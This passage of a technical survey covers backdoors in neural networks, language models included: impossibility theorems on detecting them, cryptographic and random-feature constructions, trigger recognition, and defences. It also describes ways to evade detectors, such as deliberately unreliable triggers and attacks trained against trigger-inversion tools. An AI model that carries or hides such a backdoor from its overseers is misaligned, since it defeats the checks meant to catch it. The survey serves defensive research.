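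Finally, an attacker can accept a backdoor that often fails, which is reasonable if they can try the trigger many times. Reese and colleagues tested detectors on backdoored models that TrojAI had left out of its competitions because their triggers were too unreliable. In the language-model round, the best detectors from four teams had been perfect on reliable backdoors. On 12 models with less reliable ones, their results varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. But in an earlier round on question answering, most detectors did almost as well as they had on reliable backdoors, even though most of the triggers scored between 0.1 and 0.4 out of 1. These backdoors were unreliable by accident, so one made unreliable on purpose might be better at evading detection.

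An unreliable trigger also lowers suspiciousness scores. Suppose the backdoor in the three-neuron example works on only 15 of the 50 triggered pictures. Neuron A, which responds to the trigger, might be active in 14 of the 15 failing runs, 34 passing runs on triggered pictures, and 10 runs on clean ones. Its Ochiai score then drops from 0.89 to 0.47. An investigator who knows the trigger can undo this by labelling each run according to whether its picture contains the trigger.

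### What the theorems cover

Several theorems limit what any defender can do, whatever method they use. They answer different questions:

| Result | What the defender has | What the defender wants to know | Is it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Answers to chosen inputs | Does the model have a backdoor? | Not in reasonable time, for any kind of model |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Weights and training data | Does the model have a backdoor? | Not in reasonable time, for two simple kinds of network |
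| Pichler and colleagues | The model and clean examples | Does the model have a backdoor, whatever the attack? | Not with one detector for all cases |
| Christiano and colleagues | The model and one input | Is this input a trigger? | Sometimes |
| Kaneko | The model and many labelled triggers | What rule defines the trigger? | Yes, if the backdoor came only through labels |

None of these theorems asks which part of the network carries the backdoor.

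Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few digits. In their first construction, the company adds a circuit that checks the input for a valid signature and changes the answer when it finds one. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most cryptography requires), nobody without the signing key can efficiently find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. Reading the weights doesn't help find such an input, but it may reveal the signature checker, because the construction isn't designed to hide it.

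Their second construction does hide from someone who has the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that this is a strictly stronger guarantee, since such a person can also run any test that uses only the model's answers. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random, so that training adjusts only the output layer:

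h(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The gᵢ and bᵢ are random and the wᵢ come from training. The attacker trains the network honestly and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain lattice problems, which concern grids of points, are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can tell the tampered network from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove something similar for a random network with a different activation function, assuming that a different problem is hard. They leave open whether these backdoors can survive further gradient descent, so the theorem doesn't cover an ordinary deep network.

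Slides from an MIT course describe a construction in which the weights of honest and backdoored models have almost the same statistical distribution, so someone who looks only at the weights could hardly tell the models apart, even with unlimited computing power. The construction also requires a random first layer that compresses its input.

Pichler and colleagues show a limit on backdoor detection that doesn't depend on cryptography. In their setting, an attacker may replace a share of the training examples before someone trains a network on them by a standard method. The detector gets the network and some clean examples, and must determine whether there was an attack. The clean and poisoned examples must come from clearly different distributions. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than random guessing on some combination of clean data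 and attack. This remains true if the detector also gets the training data and an exact description of the clean distribution.

When the number of possible examples |X| is finite, a detector with an error rate of at most α needs roughly

N ≥ √(β|X| ln(1/(2α)))

training examples, where β is the overlap allowed between the clean and poisoned distributions. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the minimum is 10⁹⁴² examples for handwritten digits in MNIST and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, it is only a few dozen.

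These numbers are so large because the theorem is about a single detector that must work for every possible kind of clean data, including data that looks nothing like real pictures. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific cases. The theorem doesn't apply to a defender who makes correct assumptions about the data or the attack, and the bound disappears if poisoned examples never resemble clean ones. The result is a good reason to distrust a claim that a detector works against any backdoor, but it doesn't show that a particular detector will fail on a particular model.

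### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano and colleagues give the defender an input as well as a model. In their game, the attacker first chooses a clean function f and a distribution of ordinary inputs. A trigger x\* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker next chooses a backdoored function f\* that disagrees with f on x\* but on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random ordinary input or f\* with the trigger, and must decide which pair it was given.

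The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of the two functions, and the defender couldn't tell which was clean. Real attackers choose their own triggers, so the positive results may be too optimistic.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − c·d·ε, and at least one half, where c is a constant and d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given kind can label in every possible way. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its own research. A network with a billion parameters is therefore defensible in this sense if ε, the fraction of ordinary answers that the backdoor changes, is far below one in a billion.

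Rarer backdoors are easier to recognise when the defender compares the suspect with new models trained on its answers. The defender trains each new model on the suspect's answers to a separate sample of ordinary inputs, then takes their majority answer on the input in question. If the majority disagrees with the suspect, the defender treats the input as a trigger. When a backdoor is rarer, the defender can collect more answers without including a bad one, which makes the new models better. Reese and colleagues report that comparing a suspect with "student" models trained from it was one of the most successful approaches for defenders who had only one model and little data.

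The exact strategy takes too long to run, but an efficient version exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. For some classes, defence is easier than learning. If the model is a decision tree of moderate size and the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check how many tests the tree applied to an input before reaching an output, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs is usually at the end of a long branch.

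For general logical circuits, however, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof relies on one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. An attacker who sets the weights by hand is less constrained, but the proof concerns a specially built clean function, so it doesn't show that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a given language model.

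### After the first failing run

These results look less discouraging once an investigator has confirmed a failing run. The signature backdoor is the clearest case. Testing the model's answers will almost certainly never reveal it, but if the attacker uses one failing input, the investigator can compare that run with a passing one. In the basic construction, the signature checker's output changes only when the signature is valid, so it would get a perfect suspiciousness score, and silencing it would disable the backdoor.

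The failing input wouldn't help the investigator create more triggers, because each new message needs its own signature. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that obfuscation might also make the checker harder to remove without damaging the model, but they note that known obfuscation guarantees are too weak to ensure that someone with the weights couldn't detect it.

The random-feature backdoor has the opposite properties. The attacker adds the same secret pattern to every input, so an investigator with one triggered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the complete trigger. But the pattern reverses the sign of every hidden neuron's output, so no small group of neurons carries the backdoor. Restoring some neurons' original values changes the answer back once those neurons contribute more than half of the original total. Many different groups of neurons can do this, and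 none of them is the backdoor's location.

In the obfuscated circuit, the clean and backdoored functions differ on a single input. A defender who has confirmed that this input fails knows the whole trigger and can block it, even if they still cannot read the circuit. A confirmed failure also gives the defender some of the information about the attack that Pichler and colleagues' detector lacks.

Kaneko's theorem applies when the defender has many confirmed failures. It assumes that the secret trigger rule influenced training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, meaning whether each example got the bad answer. A successful attack is then a learning algorithm, because it uses labelled examples to produce a model that recognises new triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well.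 So the attacker can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this with triggers made of 16 numbers and a key known only to the attacker. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers with secret weights, both sides' models stayed at about 50%. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

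The defender still has to get the examples. In the experiment with sets of strings, Kaneko also tried examples found by trigger inversion, which used the known bad answer but not the true rule. These worked as well as correctly labelled examples when the trigger had one or two strings. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000. The defender also ends up with only a rule for recognising triggers, and still needs activation patching or a similar method to find which components respond to them.

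### What defenders can do

Keeping the choice of method secret takes little effort and may help a defender against a particular attacker, but only until that attacker discovers the method or prepares for every likely one. The TrojAI team that built several of the best trigger-inversion tools also built an attack that evaded such tools while remaining effective.

Goldwasser and colleagues propose a defence that adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. This neutralises any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does, without the defender having to detect or locate anything. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that makes larger changes, and adding more noise makes the model worse at its ordinary task.

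Using several different methods is safer than keeping one method secret, because the attacker has to evade all of them. If a backdoor has an 80% chance of escaping each of five independent methods, it has a 33% chance of escaping all five. Published methods are unlikely to be independent, because most rely on similar assumptions. Reese and colleagues found that combinations of detectors from different teams did better than those from a single team, which suggests that variety helps. They did not test the combinations against an attacker who had trained against every detector in them.

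Interventions are harder to evade than correlations. An attacker can train a network so that no neuron's activity stands out, but something inside it must still produce the bad answer. If an investigator replaces all the values in one layer, at every token position, with those from a passing run, the rest of the network has to give the passing answer. Delta debugging can start from this full replacement and look for a smaller set of values that also works. The attacker can only influence how large that set is, how many alternatives there are, and how much silencing them harms the network. These can be serious obstacles, because redundancy pushes the search towards its worst case and the random-feature backdoor makes its result meaningless. Testing groups of elements in both directions deals with simple redundancy.

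Every cryptographic backdoor that Kaneko lists enters through the weights, the training randomness or a direct choice of function. A developer who trains the model with trusted code and random numbers closes those routes, so the attacker can only tamper with the data. In that case, Kaneko's result rules out a cryptographic secret in the labels, but it doesn't cover poisoned inputs constructed around a secret key.

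A customer who hires a company to train a model could demand a mathematical proof that the training followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, unless the customer supplies them. Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training itself. The customer must also specify the whole procedure, which is difficult if they hired the company for its expertise.

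Controlling the data is harder, because a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. It is more realistic to keep the data, the checkpoints and a record of the random numbers used in training. ARC suggests that information about how a model was trained might make triggers recognisable even in an obfuscated model. In ARC's own construction, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily tell the two functions apart. An honest developer's records won't contain that key if an outsider poisoned the data. But if an investigator later finds an input that triggers the backdoor, the records let them search the checkpoints and training examples as well as the finished network.
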